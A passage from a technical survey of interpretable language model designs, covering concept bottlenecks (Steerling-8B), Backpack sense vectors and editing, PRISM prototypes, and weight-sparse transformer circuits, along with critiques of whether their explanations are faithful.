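concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the worked example, this is (3.7 + 1.2) / 5.5 = 0.89. Steerling-8B averaged 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after instruction tuning.

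The score counts unknown concepts as explained, so it doesn't show that named concepts explain 88% of each prediction. If the known concepts contributed 0.2 and the unknown ones 4.7, the score would still be 0.89, but the reader would learn almost nothing. The 101,196 unknown concepts are also less distinct than they might seem, because the designers save memory by building all of the concept vectors from the same 256 directions.

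Using absolute values can also make the score high when most of the logit comes from the residual. If the known concepts contribute +10, the unknown ones −9 and the residual +2, the logit is 3, and two thirds of it comes from the residual. The score is still 19/21, or 0.90, because the two large contributions count in full even though they nearly cancel out.

Known and unknown concepts were also less cleanly separated after instruction tuning, when the independence loss rose from 1.55 to 2.86. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where a user's message and the reply can differ a lot.

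#### Do the names match the causes?

The forum post *Steerling-8B*, a response to the model's release announcement, raises the more basic objection that training a model to match concept labels could make it "appear interpretable" even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. Its author asks for expert opinions and doesn't offer a way to test the objection.

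The objection is too strong if taken literally, because adding a concept's vector does change the text, and the tokens that concepts favour mostly fit their names. But a concept can influence the output without being the reason for a particular word. For example, a head could learn to recognise film reviews from the hidden state and match the labels, while the model chose "superb" because of other information in the hidden state.

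The reported concept loss of 0.002 does not show that the model detects concepts reliably. In a held-out sample, the labelling model assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts per passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002.

Shani regards this as an open problem for the whole approach because the field has no accepted way to tell a concept that a model encodes from a feature that merely correlates with the training signal. One possible test is retraining the model from different random starting points to see whether its concepts stay the same. Researchers have done this for concepts found after training, but extending such tests to built-in concepts is still an open challenge. Retraining Steerling-8B would keep the concept names the same by design, so the test would have to compare what activates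 each concept and how that activation affects the output.

#### What Guide Labs promises

Madsen and colleagues promise answers only to specified questions, and in their summary of the report they call Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model". The opaque backbone is not a failure by that standard, but it limits how useful the answers are, because the sum leaves out every step inside the backbone's 32 layers, such as inferring Texas from Dallas.

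Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the result, because it offers the model to users through a product called Clarity. The company has released the base and instruction-tuned models and the attribution and steering tools, so other researchers can measure how much of each prediction comes from the known concepts alone, which is the most important missing number.

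## Can each predicted token be traced to word senses or training examples?

Steerling-8B's explanation of a token uses named concepts from a prepared list, so someone has to check that each name fits what the model does. Backpack models and PRISM don't use such a list. A Backpack model builds each prediction from the words already in the text, while PRISM builds it from recurring patterns in the training data. A reader can compare the parts of the explanation with those words or with passages the model trained on.

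### Sixteen vectors for every word

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, give every token in the vocabulary 16 sense vectors, which stay the same wherever the token appears. To predict the next token, the model computes

o = Σⱼ Σₛ αⱼₛ cₛ(xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the token at position j, cₛ(xⱼ) is its sense vector number s, and αⱼₛ is a weight that is never negative. The output layer multiplies o by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Since both steps only multiply and add, anyone can pass a single sense vector through the output layer by itself. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and

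logit of token y = sum over all positions and senses of (weight × score of y under that sense)

The scores are fixed after training, and only the weights depend on the text. A transformer processes the text so far and, for each of the 16 senses, gives the positions weights that sum to 1, as an attention head does. The sense vectors for "drags" contain no information about the surrounding words, unlike the hidden states behind an attention map.

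The model learns what each sense contains during training. One sense of "science" favours "fiction", another "experiments" and a third "settled". The same sense number often has a similar role for different words. Sense 3 favours likely next words, such as "cutter" after "pizza" and "rate" after "interest". Sense 7 links names to their associations, such as "Apple" to "iCloud" and "Siri". Gao and colleagues describe the senses as different meanings of a word, but Hewitt and colleagues say the senses reflect what is useful for prediction and don't match dictionary senses. They also point out that a list of top words shows only a small part of a sense, because each sense scores every word in the vocabulary.

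### One pronoun, worked through

For many professions, sense 10 encodes a gender stereotype. Sense 10 of "nurse" gives "She" a score of +11.62 and "he" −11.39, while sense 10 of "developer" gives "She" −15.27. The table shows how such a sense might affect the word predicted after "My nurse said that". The scores for "nurse" are real but truncated to whole numbers, and the other numbers are invented.

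| Source | Weight | Score for "she" | Score for "he" | Contribution to "she" | Contribution to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse", sense 10 | 0.1 | +11 | −11 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| "that", sense 3 | 0.4 | +5 | +5.5 | +2.0 | +2.2 |
| All other senses | | | | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Logit | | | | +4.4 | +2.4 |

The logits differ by 2.0, so "she" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "he". Without sense 10 of "nurse", the logits would be 3.3 for "she" and 3.5 for "he", and "he" would be 1.2 times as likely as "she".

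In another sentence, the transformer might give the sense a weight of 0.05, and the sense would contribute +0.55 and −0.55. Context can change only the size of these contributions, not their direction, because the weight is never negative. The transformer computes the weights without using the sense vectors, so editing a sense leaves every weight for that text unchanged. The effect of an edit on the next token's logits is therefore known in advance. In an ordinary transformer, changing the representation of "nurse" would affect every later layer in ways that depend on the rest of the sentence.

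Hewitt and colleagues tested the edit on simple prompts that each mentioned one profession. For each prompt, they divided the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by the probability of the other. An unbiased model would average 1.

| Model | Before | After removing the gender information | After tuning the removal for each profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 4.34 | 2.88 | 2.16 |
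| Transformer | 7.02 | 6.72 | 7.02 |

In the transformer, taking the direction that separates "he" from "she" out of the profession's input vector did almost nothing to reduce bias. Deleting sense 10 removed a large part of the Backpack's bias. The rest must come from other senses or from how the Backpack's internal transformer weights the senses.

### The price of the sense vectors

The Backpack matched the perplexity of a transformer the same size as its weighting network, but its sense vectors made it larger and slower.

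| | Backpack | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 170 million | 124 million |
| Perplexity on held-out web text | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Accuracy at predicting a word from distant context | 37.5% | 34.9% |
| Accuracy on a test of English grammar | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| Time per batch | 0.36 s | 0.26 s |

A fairer comparison would give the transformer 170 million parameters too, and the transformer would probably win. The number of senses also matters a lot. In a shorter experiment with a smaller model, perplexity fell from 38.6 with one sense per word to 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. But more senses make the explanation longer: with 16 senses and 500 tokens of text, the sum for the next token has 8,000 terms.

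### The weights carry the reasoning

Suppose a review ends with "The service was not good, so I would not", and the model has to continue it. None of the senses of "good" can reverse its own effect, so the network that sets the weights has to recognise the negation and shift weight to other senses, perhaps from "good" to "not". A reader could see from the sum where the weight went, but not that the network had recognised a negation. If "not" mainly affects the weights of other words, its own terms in the sum may be close to zero, which could make it look irrelevant even though it is important.

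Hewitt and colleagues think that a good enough weighting network can handle negation as long as the text contains the necessary senses. But the same flexibility could undermine the explanation. They note that with enough independent sense vectors, the network could treat them as arbitrary building blocks. A text of 512 tokens supplies 8,192 sense vectors, and their weighted sum has only 768 dimensions. The network could then combine senses to reach a particular output even if their usual associations had nothing to do with it. The limits on the weights make this harder but don't rule it out. Self-explaining networks have much the same weakness when their coefficients can vary freely with the input.

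Hewitt and colleagues do not consider Backpacks inherently interpretable, and they believe no architecture is. They claim only that the exact effect of each sense is useful for controlling the model.

### Teaching a model one fact at a time

The clearest practical benefit so far is editing. Hewitt and colleagues first edited senses by hand. They replaced the association with "Apple" in every sense of "MacBook" with an association with "HP", and the model then wrote about MacBooks as though HP made them. They demonstrated this with a few samples and did not measure the effect.

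Hewitt, Chen and colleagues automated the process in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024). The model gets one simple example of a desired behaviour, such as "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", and has to reproduce that behaviour in more complicated texts. The method trains only about 10 of the model's roughly 800,000 sense vectors, favouring those with more weight in the example than in ordinary text. For Nauru, it changed senses of the word fragment "aur" so that they made the fragments "Y" and "aren" more likely.

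The experiments covered six kinds of edit, including capitals, company bosses, stereotypes and the grammar of rare verbs. The strictest limit allowed an edited model's loss on general text to rise by at most 0.001%. Under that limit, sense editing raised the success rate by an average of 4.8 points from a starting rate of 29.6%, while training all the parameters raised it by 0.3 points. Most of that advantage came from pronouns and grammar. For capitals, sense editing gained 2.6 points and training all the parameters gained 2.0.

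Constant scores also make an edit hard to confine. Whenever the edited sense of "aur" gets weight, it makes "Yaren" more likely, even if the text is about another town in Nauru or contains a different word with the same fragment. Sense editing caused more unwanted changes than the other methods on texts chosen to reveal them, though it caused hardly any under the strictest limit.

An edit to a Backpack can also transfer to an ordinary language model. Hewitt and colleagues ran a Backpack before and after editing, then added the difference between its outputs to those of GPT-J, a model 35 times as large. Under the strictest limit on how much the general loss could rise, this raised GPT-J's success rate by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for the best method of training GPT-J directly. When they allowed the loss to rise by 0.1%, direct training raised the success rate more, by 11.5 points compared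 with 8.3.

### Adding senses to a finished model

Hewitt and colleagues didn't know whether Backpacks would remain competitive at larger sizes. Later work has mostly extended the design to other languages. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applies it to Chinese. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (Cruz, Adelani and Aji, 2026) adapts an English Backpack to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish by training it to represent a sentence and its translation with similar mixtures of senses.

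Turning an existing language model into a Backpack would take less compute than training one from scratch. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, tried this with a 360-million-parameter model, and perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357, depending on the method. They suspect that the sense vectors can't reproduce the hidden states the finished model relies on. With 32 senses, even the best 32 directions would capture only 84.9% of the variation in those states, and capturing 99% would take 697 directions. They don't consider this a proof, because a Backpack's sense vectors differ from text to text and could cover more than 32 directions.

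Their alternative, ACROS, leaves the original model unchanged and adds a sum of senses to its hidden state:

new hidden state = original hidden state + g × sum of senses

The gate g is a single number that starts at zero. After training, perplexity was 25.09, so almost no performance was lost. But the original hidden state still reaches the output directly, and the senses explain only what they add to it. That addition seems to be small. When Cruz and Aji strengthened one sense of a word by 20%, using the correct answers to choose the best sense, the total probability of suitable substitutes for the word rose by only about 0.16% relative to its previous value. ACROS can adjust the model precisely, but it explains the model's predictions poorly.

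### Predicting from prototypes

PRISM starts from the hidden state instead of the words. Ley and colleagues, some of whom work at Guide Labs (the company behind Steerling-8B), based it on prototype classifiers. Its prototypes are vectors in the same space as the final hidden state, so it doesn't need a huge table of weights from prototypes to vocabulary tokens.

For each token, the model goes through four steps:

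1. It computes the cosine similarity between the hidden state z and every prototype pᵢ, and sets negative values to zero.
2. It keeps the k largest similarities as activations aᵢ and drops the rest.
3. It multiplies each remaining prototype by its activation and adds up the results. Whatever this reconstruction misses becomes the residual r.
4. It passes each part through the output layer W:

logits = a₁Wp₁ + a₂Wp₂ + … + aₖWpₖ + Wr

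For example, suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and the prototypes are (0, 4.5), (4, 0) and (−3, 1). The similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.32, so the third prototype contributes nothing. The other two, weighted by their similarities, add up to 0.8 × (0, 4.5) + 0.6 × (4, 0) = (2.4, 3.6), which leaves a residual of (0.6, 0.4). If the output weights for "help" are (1, 0.5), its logit is 1.8 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 5.0, where the first two terms come from the prototypes and the last from the residual.

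Wpᵢ is a fixed list of scores and the activation is never negative, as with a Backpack's senses. PRISM also has a residual, which a Backpack lacks, so its sum would be exact for any set of prototypes, as in Steerling-8B.

#### Tying prototypes to training text

Training minimises the next-token prediction error, the size of the residual and two clustering losses. One clustering loss pulls each prototype towards the most similar hidden state in the current training batch, and the other pulls each hidden state towards its most similar prototype. Without the clustering losses, a prototype could be any direction that helps to reconstruct hidden states, even if no real text produced a state like it.

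A prototype therefore lies near the hidden states of many training contexts, but usually isn't identical to any of them. Ley and colleagues chose not to replace each prototype with its nearest training example, as some image classifiers do, because many different tokens could follow a context and the training text shows only one.

They compared different strengths of clustering in their models trained on children's stories, which have 124 million parameters and use 16 of 1,024 prototypes for each token. In the table, coverage is the similarity between a prototype and the closest hidden state in held-out text, averaged over prototypes. As before, rank is the predicted token's position among the tokens each prototype favours, taken as a weighted average over prototypes.

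| Clustering | Loss | Coverage | Rank | Increase in loss without residual | Increase in loss without prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2435 | 0.179 | 61.6 | 0.610 | 7.921 |
| Mild | 1.2448 | 0.942 | 12.8 | 0.610 | 8.085 |
| Standard | 1.2513 | 0.987 | 15.4 | 0.636 | 8.076 |
| Strong | 1.2734 | 0.997 | 11.7 | 0.726 | 7.970 |

Standard clustering lowered the typical probability of the correct token by less than 1%. Coverage rose sharply, but training rewards coverage directly, so the improvement in rank is better evidence. For a sentence about a birthday cake, the most important prototype favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "cakes" with it. Mild clustering achieved most of these improvements with an even smaller drop in probability.

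The last two columns show that the predictions depend mostly on the prototypes. With standard clustering, removing the prototypes lowers the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of about 3,200, while removing the residual lowers it by a factor of 1.9. However, the figures are almost the same without clustering, even though the prototypes are then much harder to interpret. This test measures how much of the hidden state the prototypes reconstruct, and it can't be used to distinguish a meaningful prototype from an arbitrary direction.

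#### "Fixed with a little …"

One of the stories contains the line "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little", and the model considers "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience" as likely next words. Ley and colleagues show four of the 16 active prototypes:

| Prototype | Role | Words it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | Common phrases | bit |
| 76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
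| 884 | Care and effort | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| 497 | Social support | help, love, patience |

The breakdown shows that "bit" was likely because it completes a stock phrase, and "love" because it is the kind of thing that solves a problem in a children's story. "Help" gets most of its support from prototypes 76 and 497. Readers can also look up the training contexts where each prototype is most active. For prototype 884, these contexts involve care and love, effort, and creativity.

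The roles are only summaries. In the general labelling procedure, a language model names each prototype from its top words and nearest contexts after training has finished. A bad name misleads the reader but does not affect the model. The published breakdown also combines the other 12 active prototypes and the residual in a single column, so the four named prototypes account for only part of each logit.

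#### Does the model have to be trained this way?

Ley and colleagues also fitted prototypes to a model that was already trained. They kept its transformer layers fixed and trained the prototypes and output layer, in some cases with a small extra layer in between. The loss was 1.227 to 1.249, compared with 1.251 for PRISM. But the prototypes supplied 60 to 72% of the support for the correct token, compared with 94% in a model trained from scratch, and coverage reached 0.473 at best, compared with 0.987.

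Training with prototypes seems to change the backbone as well. In PRISM's later layers, similar hidden states are more likely to activate the same prototypes than in the ordinary model. The comparison would be more informative if the already trained model's backbone had also been free to change. Still, Cruz and Aji had a similar problem with Backpacks, in that an already trained model's hidden states don't divide neatly into the parts that an interpretable design requires.

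### Prototypes at 1.6 billion parameters

The next table compares PRISM with ordinary GPT-style models that have the same backbone and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks.

| Parameters and training data | Perplexity: ordinary | PRISM | Accuracy: ordinary | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23% | 42.91% |
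| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20% | 44.88% |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89% | 48.95% |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67% | 47.32% |

PRISM stayed within 2.5 points of the models it was compared with on the benchmarks, but several of these are hard for models this small. On one two-way test, where guessing would score about 50%, every model scored between 49 and 54%. The gap is clearer in perplexity, which was 10 to 15% higher for PRISM in four of the five comparisons and 5% higher in the other. On the Nemotron data, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 10 billion.

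The 1.6-billion-parameter FineWeb-Edu run came later and used different settings, so its result doesn't show that the penalty disappears with size. It used 16,384 prototypes with 32 active per token, while the smaller models had 8,192 with 256 active. An explanation with 256 parts per token is too long for most readers.

In the largest model, prototypes add only 1.7% to the parameter count and slow training by less than 3%. Many of the prototypes represent ways to continue a phrase rather than topics. One is active after "San" and favours "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio", and another favours years such as 1945 and 1941. Such prototypes suit token-by-token prediction better than concepts that describe a whole passage.

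### Which training examples mattered?

An example that resembles a prediction didn't necessarily influence it. Steerling-8B's search tool finds only resemblance, but PRISM also supports an estimate of influence, meaning how a prediction would change if one training example had counted slightly more. The standard formula is

influence = g(prediction) · H⁻¹ g(example)

Each g is a gradient, which measures how changing the model's parameters would affect the loss on that prediction or example. The matrix H describes the curvature of the loss, including how a change in one parameter alters the effect of another. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, H would have over 10¹⁸ entries, so all practical methods approximate it.

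Ley and colleagues calculate influence only through the prototype vectors. A training token directly affects only the few prototypes that are active for it, so the researchers can store a short record of these for every training token. To explain a new prediction, they compute its gradient once and compare it with the records.

Part of the curvature comes from individual prototypes, and part comes from prototypes that are often active together. Stronger clustering increases the individual part, so an approximation that treats each prototype separately loses less information.

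On the children's stories, this was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, an established method that uses the whole model. Almost all of the speedup came from the stored records. Without them, the prototype method was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC. The fast version kept roughly 80% of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation ranked in the top 5%. Its rankings also overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, though the comparison covered only five query texts.

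None of this shows that the chosen examples were responsible for the prediction. A direct test would remove them, retrain the model and check whether the prediction changes. Ley and colleagues leave such retraining studies to future work, and they don't treat EK-FAC as the correct answer. Their scores also ignore any effect a training example had on the backbone, such as teaching it to recognise a certain kind of context. The backbone contains over 98% of the largest model's parameters. The method also scores individual tokens, so it doesn't yet identify which document was responsible for a whole answer.

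### Changing the prototypes

Researchers can also turn PRISM's prototypes up or down. Ley and colleagues trained a small controller to adjust the active prototypes on multiple-choice questions, leaving the model unchanged. Average accuracy on four tasks rose by 2.7 points. The same procedure raised accuracy by 0.3 points with features that a separate method had extracted from the finished model.

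When asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED, the model answered "white light". The controller changed the answer to "heat" by weakening a prototype for colours and strengthening two for electricity and heat. Training passages associated with those prototypes explain that incandescent bulbs turn much of their electricity into heat. These passages make the correction easy to follow, but they don't show that the model learned the fact from them.

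Another experiment suppressed sexual content. A keyword search flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes, and subtracting five times their contribution lowered the average score for sexual content from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2. Text quality stayed about the same, according to the language model that judged 50,000 pairs of texts. This intervention was much stronger than switching the prototypes off, and it included flagged prototypes that weren't active for a token. The result therefore shows that prototypes are useful for steering, but not that these 86 had caused the original content. Some of them concerned gender in general, with top words such as "female" and "transgender", so the filter could suppress harmless text too.

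### Two different gaps

The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas shows the limits of each explanation. A Backpack would have to produce "Austin" from a weighted sum of the senses of words in the question. A sense of "Dallas" might favour places in Texas, and a sense of "capital" might favour the names of capitals. The sum would link the answer to both words, which PRISM's sum would not. But "Texas" isn't in the question, so its senses aren't in the sum. If the model inferred the state, that step could appear only indirectly, in the weights, and the network that computes them is as large as the ordinary transformer in the comparison.

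PRISM might match the hidden state to a prototype for naming state capitals and show training sentences that end in "Austin" or "Sacramento". This would reveal what kind of prediction the model was making, but the explanation might not include the words "Dallas" and "Texas", because the backbone would have combined the clues before PRISM compared the hidden state with the prototypes.

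## Can the computation inside the layers be made readable?

Concept layers and prototypes explain the last step of a prediction. To show how a model got from Dallas to Texas, we need readable parts earlier in the computation, and neurons are the obvious candidates. A neuron is a unit in the middle of a feed-forward block. It computes a single number, its activation, from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the hidden state.

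If each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, a person could follow the computation from neuron to neuron. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### More features than neurons

The leading explanation for such neurons has been superposition. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a pattern across several neurons instead of a neuron of its own. Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and has to keep track of three topics:

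| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can test for law by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in law's row and adding the products. The result is 1 for a text about law and −0.5 for a text about cooking or football. If the layer sets negative results to zero, the test is exact for texts about a single topic. A text about both law and cooking produces activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and each topic then registers at only half strength. The scheme therefore works well when topics rarely occur together, as is the case for most pairs. But nobody could label neuron 1 with a single topic, because all three topics change its activation.

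Researchers usually try to make a network readable after it has been trained. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. This reconstruction is only approximate, so part of the computation stays unexplained. Designers of interpretable architectures instead try to train a network whose features are less mixed together from the start.

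### Limiting what is active

Elhage and colleagues made an early attempt to make the computation inside the layers readable in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They replaced the activation function with one that multiplies each neuron's value by its share in a softmax over all the neurons in the layer. With three neurons at 4, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and the outputs are 3.64, 0.045 and 0.045. Strong neurons suppress weak ones, so a feature spread thinly over many neurons produces a weaker output than one concentrated in a few.

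More neurons had a recognisable meaning, and the model predicted text about as well as before. But other features appeared to become harder to see. To keep its performance, the model needed an extra step that rescales the outputs, and this step can enlarge small values again. Some features may therefore have remained as small values spread across neurons that looked inactive. The number of neurons with a recognisable meaning would rise whether or not this happened, so it doesn't measure how much of the computation has become readable.

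In their survey, Gao and colleagues describe codebook features, a design by Tamkin and colleagues that replaces a model's hidden states with combinations of a few vectors from a learned codebook. Training minimises the error in predicting text plus the error in reconstructing the original hidden state. If the codebook for one layer had 1,000 entries and the model used eight at a time, a reader could write down the layer's whole state as eight entry numbers. This leaves less room for faint patterns, because an entry is either in use or not and can't carry hidden information in its strength, as a concept score can. The entries come without names, so people have to work out their meanings from the texts that trigger them. The experiments used fairly small language models and few tasks, and Gao and colleagues leave open how the method would work on larger models.

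Other designers start from mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feed-forward block with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. An ordinary expert handles too many kinds of text to have a useful name. MONET makes the experts much narrower by using 262,144 of them per layer. Storing them all separately would take too much memory, so it builds them by pairing 512 first halves with 512 second halves. Its developers could remove much of a model's knowledge of one subject by switching off the relevant experts, with little effect on other subjects. MoE-X keeps most neurons inactive even inside the chosen experts, and its router favours experts that would have few active neurons. Its developers reported neurons that were easier to interpret and a lower perplexity than GPT-2's.

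All of these designs reduce the number of parts in use at one time, but not the number of connections between parts. Someone who asks why a particular expert or neuron was active may therefore still have to check thousands of inputs.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead removed most of the connections while training small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. (This is Leo Gao of OpenAI, not Yutong Gao, the survey's first author.) After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

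In such a model, a neuron can read from and write to only a few of the numbers in the hidden state. Spreading one concept over many neurons would use up connections needed elsewhere, so training favours using few neurons for each concept.

To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because `.add` should follow a set and `+=` a string.

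For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still does the job. They used the word "node" for a single neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a single place where a block reads from or writes to the hidden state. Each node gets a switch. A node that is switched off doesn't disappear, but stays fixed at its average activation over the training text. The search then minimises

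cost = error on the task + λ × number of nodes switched on

Each switch is a yes-or-no choice of the kind that makes rationale selectors hard to train, and the researchers again used a smooth approximation to learn them. They stopped at a task loss of 0.15, where the typical probability of the correct answer is 0.86.

The sparse model and an ordinary model predicted code equally well, but the sparse model's circuits needed only about one sixteenth as many connections to reach the same performance. These circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. When the researchers disabled only the nodes in a circuit, the model did much worse on the task. Making the model sparser at a fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening it without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

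### How the model closes a quotation

The simplest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps.

1. The first feed-forward block contains two relevant neurons. One has a positive activation at any opening quotation mark. The other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to decide where to attend and the second to decide what to copy. It therefore copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the text, where it raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

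As an invented example, suppose the text has ten tokens, with an attention score of 5 at the opening mark and 0 everywhere else. The softmax gives the opening mark a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 0.94. If the copied value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head adds +0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines the answer.

Unlike an attention map, this account includes what the head copies and how the model computed it. The main components of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to this task. Gao and colleagues think someone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task.

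### A circuit that predicted a mistake

Another task is to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. A nested list such as `[[1, 2], [3, 4` needs two. The circuit detects every opening bracket, and an attention head then averages these detections over the whole text. A second head predicts `]]` if the average is above a threshold.

Averaging is a poor way to count opening brackets. Suppose the model classifies a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets among 10 tokens scores 0.2, and a flat list with 1 among 10 scores 0.1, so the model gets both right. But a nested list with 2 opening brackets among 40 tokens scores only 0.05, so the model would probably misclassify it as flat. A flat list that follows a comment with two stray opening brackets might score 3/12, or 0.25, and the model would probably misclassify it as nested.

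The numbers are invented, but the researchers made both predictions from the circuit and confirmed them. Long lists caused errors in the isolated circuit, the complete sparse model, and ordinary models of similar ability. This result is better evidence for their account of the mechanism than the circuit's size is, because a wrong account would probably not have led them to predict such a specific failure.

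This account is less complete than the one for quotation marks. The components described here have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out another 59 nodes with 1,217 more connections. They also simplified the circuit by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate.

### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. Better software could reduce this gap but not close it, because graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. On one common chip, the units that handle solid blocks are about 16 times as fast as the rest. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models will probably never match the strongest models. They hope to build one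 as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, but so far they have not kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Analysing circuits also takes considerable human work. The researchers analysed three, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about one working day. At that rate, analysing a model with even a thousand such behaviours would take several years. Not every node had a single meaning, and some carried information in how strongly they activated, so a label like "inside a list" would be incomplete.

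Since sparse models can't replace ordinary ones, the researchers tried using them to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with a pair of translators (called bridges) before every attention and feed-forward block. One translator turns the ordinary model's hidden state into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse. A researcher can then change a readable node in the sparse model, translate the change and apply it to the ordinary model. Switching the quotation-mark node from double to single made the ordinary model much more likely to close with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a node that distinguishes `while True` from `return True` had a weaker effect. These are two examples in a four-layer model, and the researchers call them preliminary.

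### Did the search find the model's own circuit?

A search for any small set of nodes that performs well might assemble a mechanism that the model never used. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits for two pronoun tasks, though the advantage was less consistent for telling questions from statements. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four reasons to distrust them.

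Drori also searched for circuits that perform a nonsense task, continuing a sentence about a girl with "when" and a sentence about a boy with "is". There was no reason to expect the model to have learned this rule, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes followed it over 95% of the time. That circuit was larger than the one for the real task of choosing "she" or "he", which needed about 10 nodes, but it shows that switching off the right nodes can create a behaviour as well as reveal one the model already has.

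Some circuits also left out an important part of the computation. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name, but in the isolated circuit it gave every token equal weight. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only nodes that were active only at names.

Individual nodes could have a different meaning in the full model than in an isolated circuit. One node separated questions from other sentences in an isolated circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence had no such relation to whether the sentence was a question.

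The last test used new inputs. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him". Drori ran the search only on sentences where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model still chose correctly 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second name. Of 100 searches from different starting points, 77 reached the required performance, but many of those found only the rule based on the second name.

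In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe the same danger across the field, where many interpretability methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, roughly as Drori did.

The criticism applies to the search, and Drori says it has little bearing on sparse training itself. Drori set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues had used average values. Drori concedes that averages might have been more faithful, but they led to circuits of about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. In the replies, one researcher was surprised that averages gave larger circuits, having generally found the opposite, but praised the evidence that nodes change their behaviour. Another proposed a stricter test in which an adversary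 chooses which discarded nodes to restore, so that a circuit can't depend on errors that happen to cancel out.

Gao and colleagues had already warned that their circuits would not pass the strictest available test, which requires a circuit to keep working when the discarded nodes take any of their normal values, not just their averages. Still, the bracket circuit correctly predicted what the complete model would do on unusual inputs, which is the kind of test that Drori's pronoun circuits failed. Gao and colleagues reported such a prediction for only this one circuit.

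### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search. They set a single weight in the full model to zero and record where the predictions change most. From these places, a language model writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". The rules are small Python functions, so a computer can check them.

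The check removes the weight, then restores it only on tokens where the rule applies, and separately only on the other tokens. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If the increase is only 0.0001 with the weight restored where the rule applies, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If the increase is 0.0008 with the weight restored only on the other tokens, they recover 20%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all tokens.

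The next table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed each test. Pythia-70m is a small ordinary language model. The strictest test requires a reliably high average over ten new samples of text.

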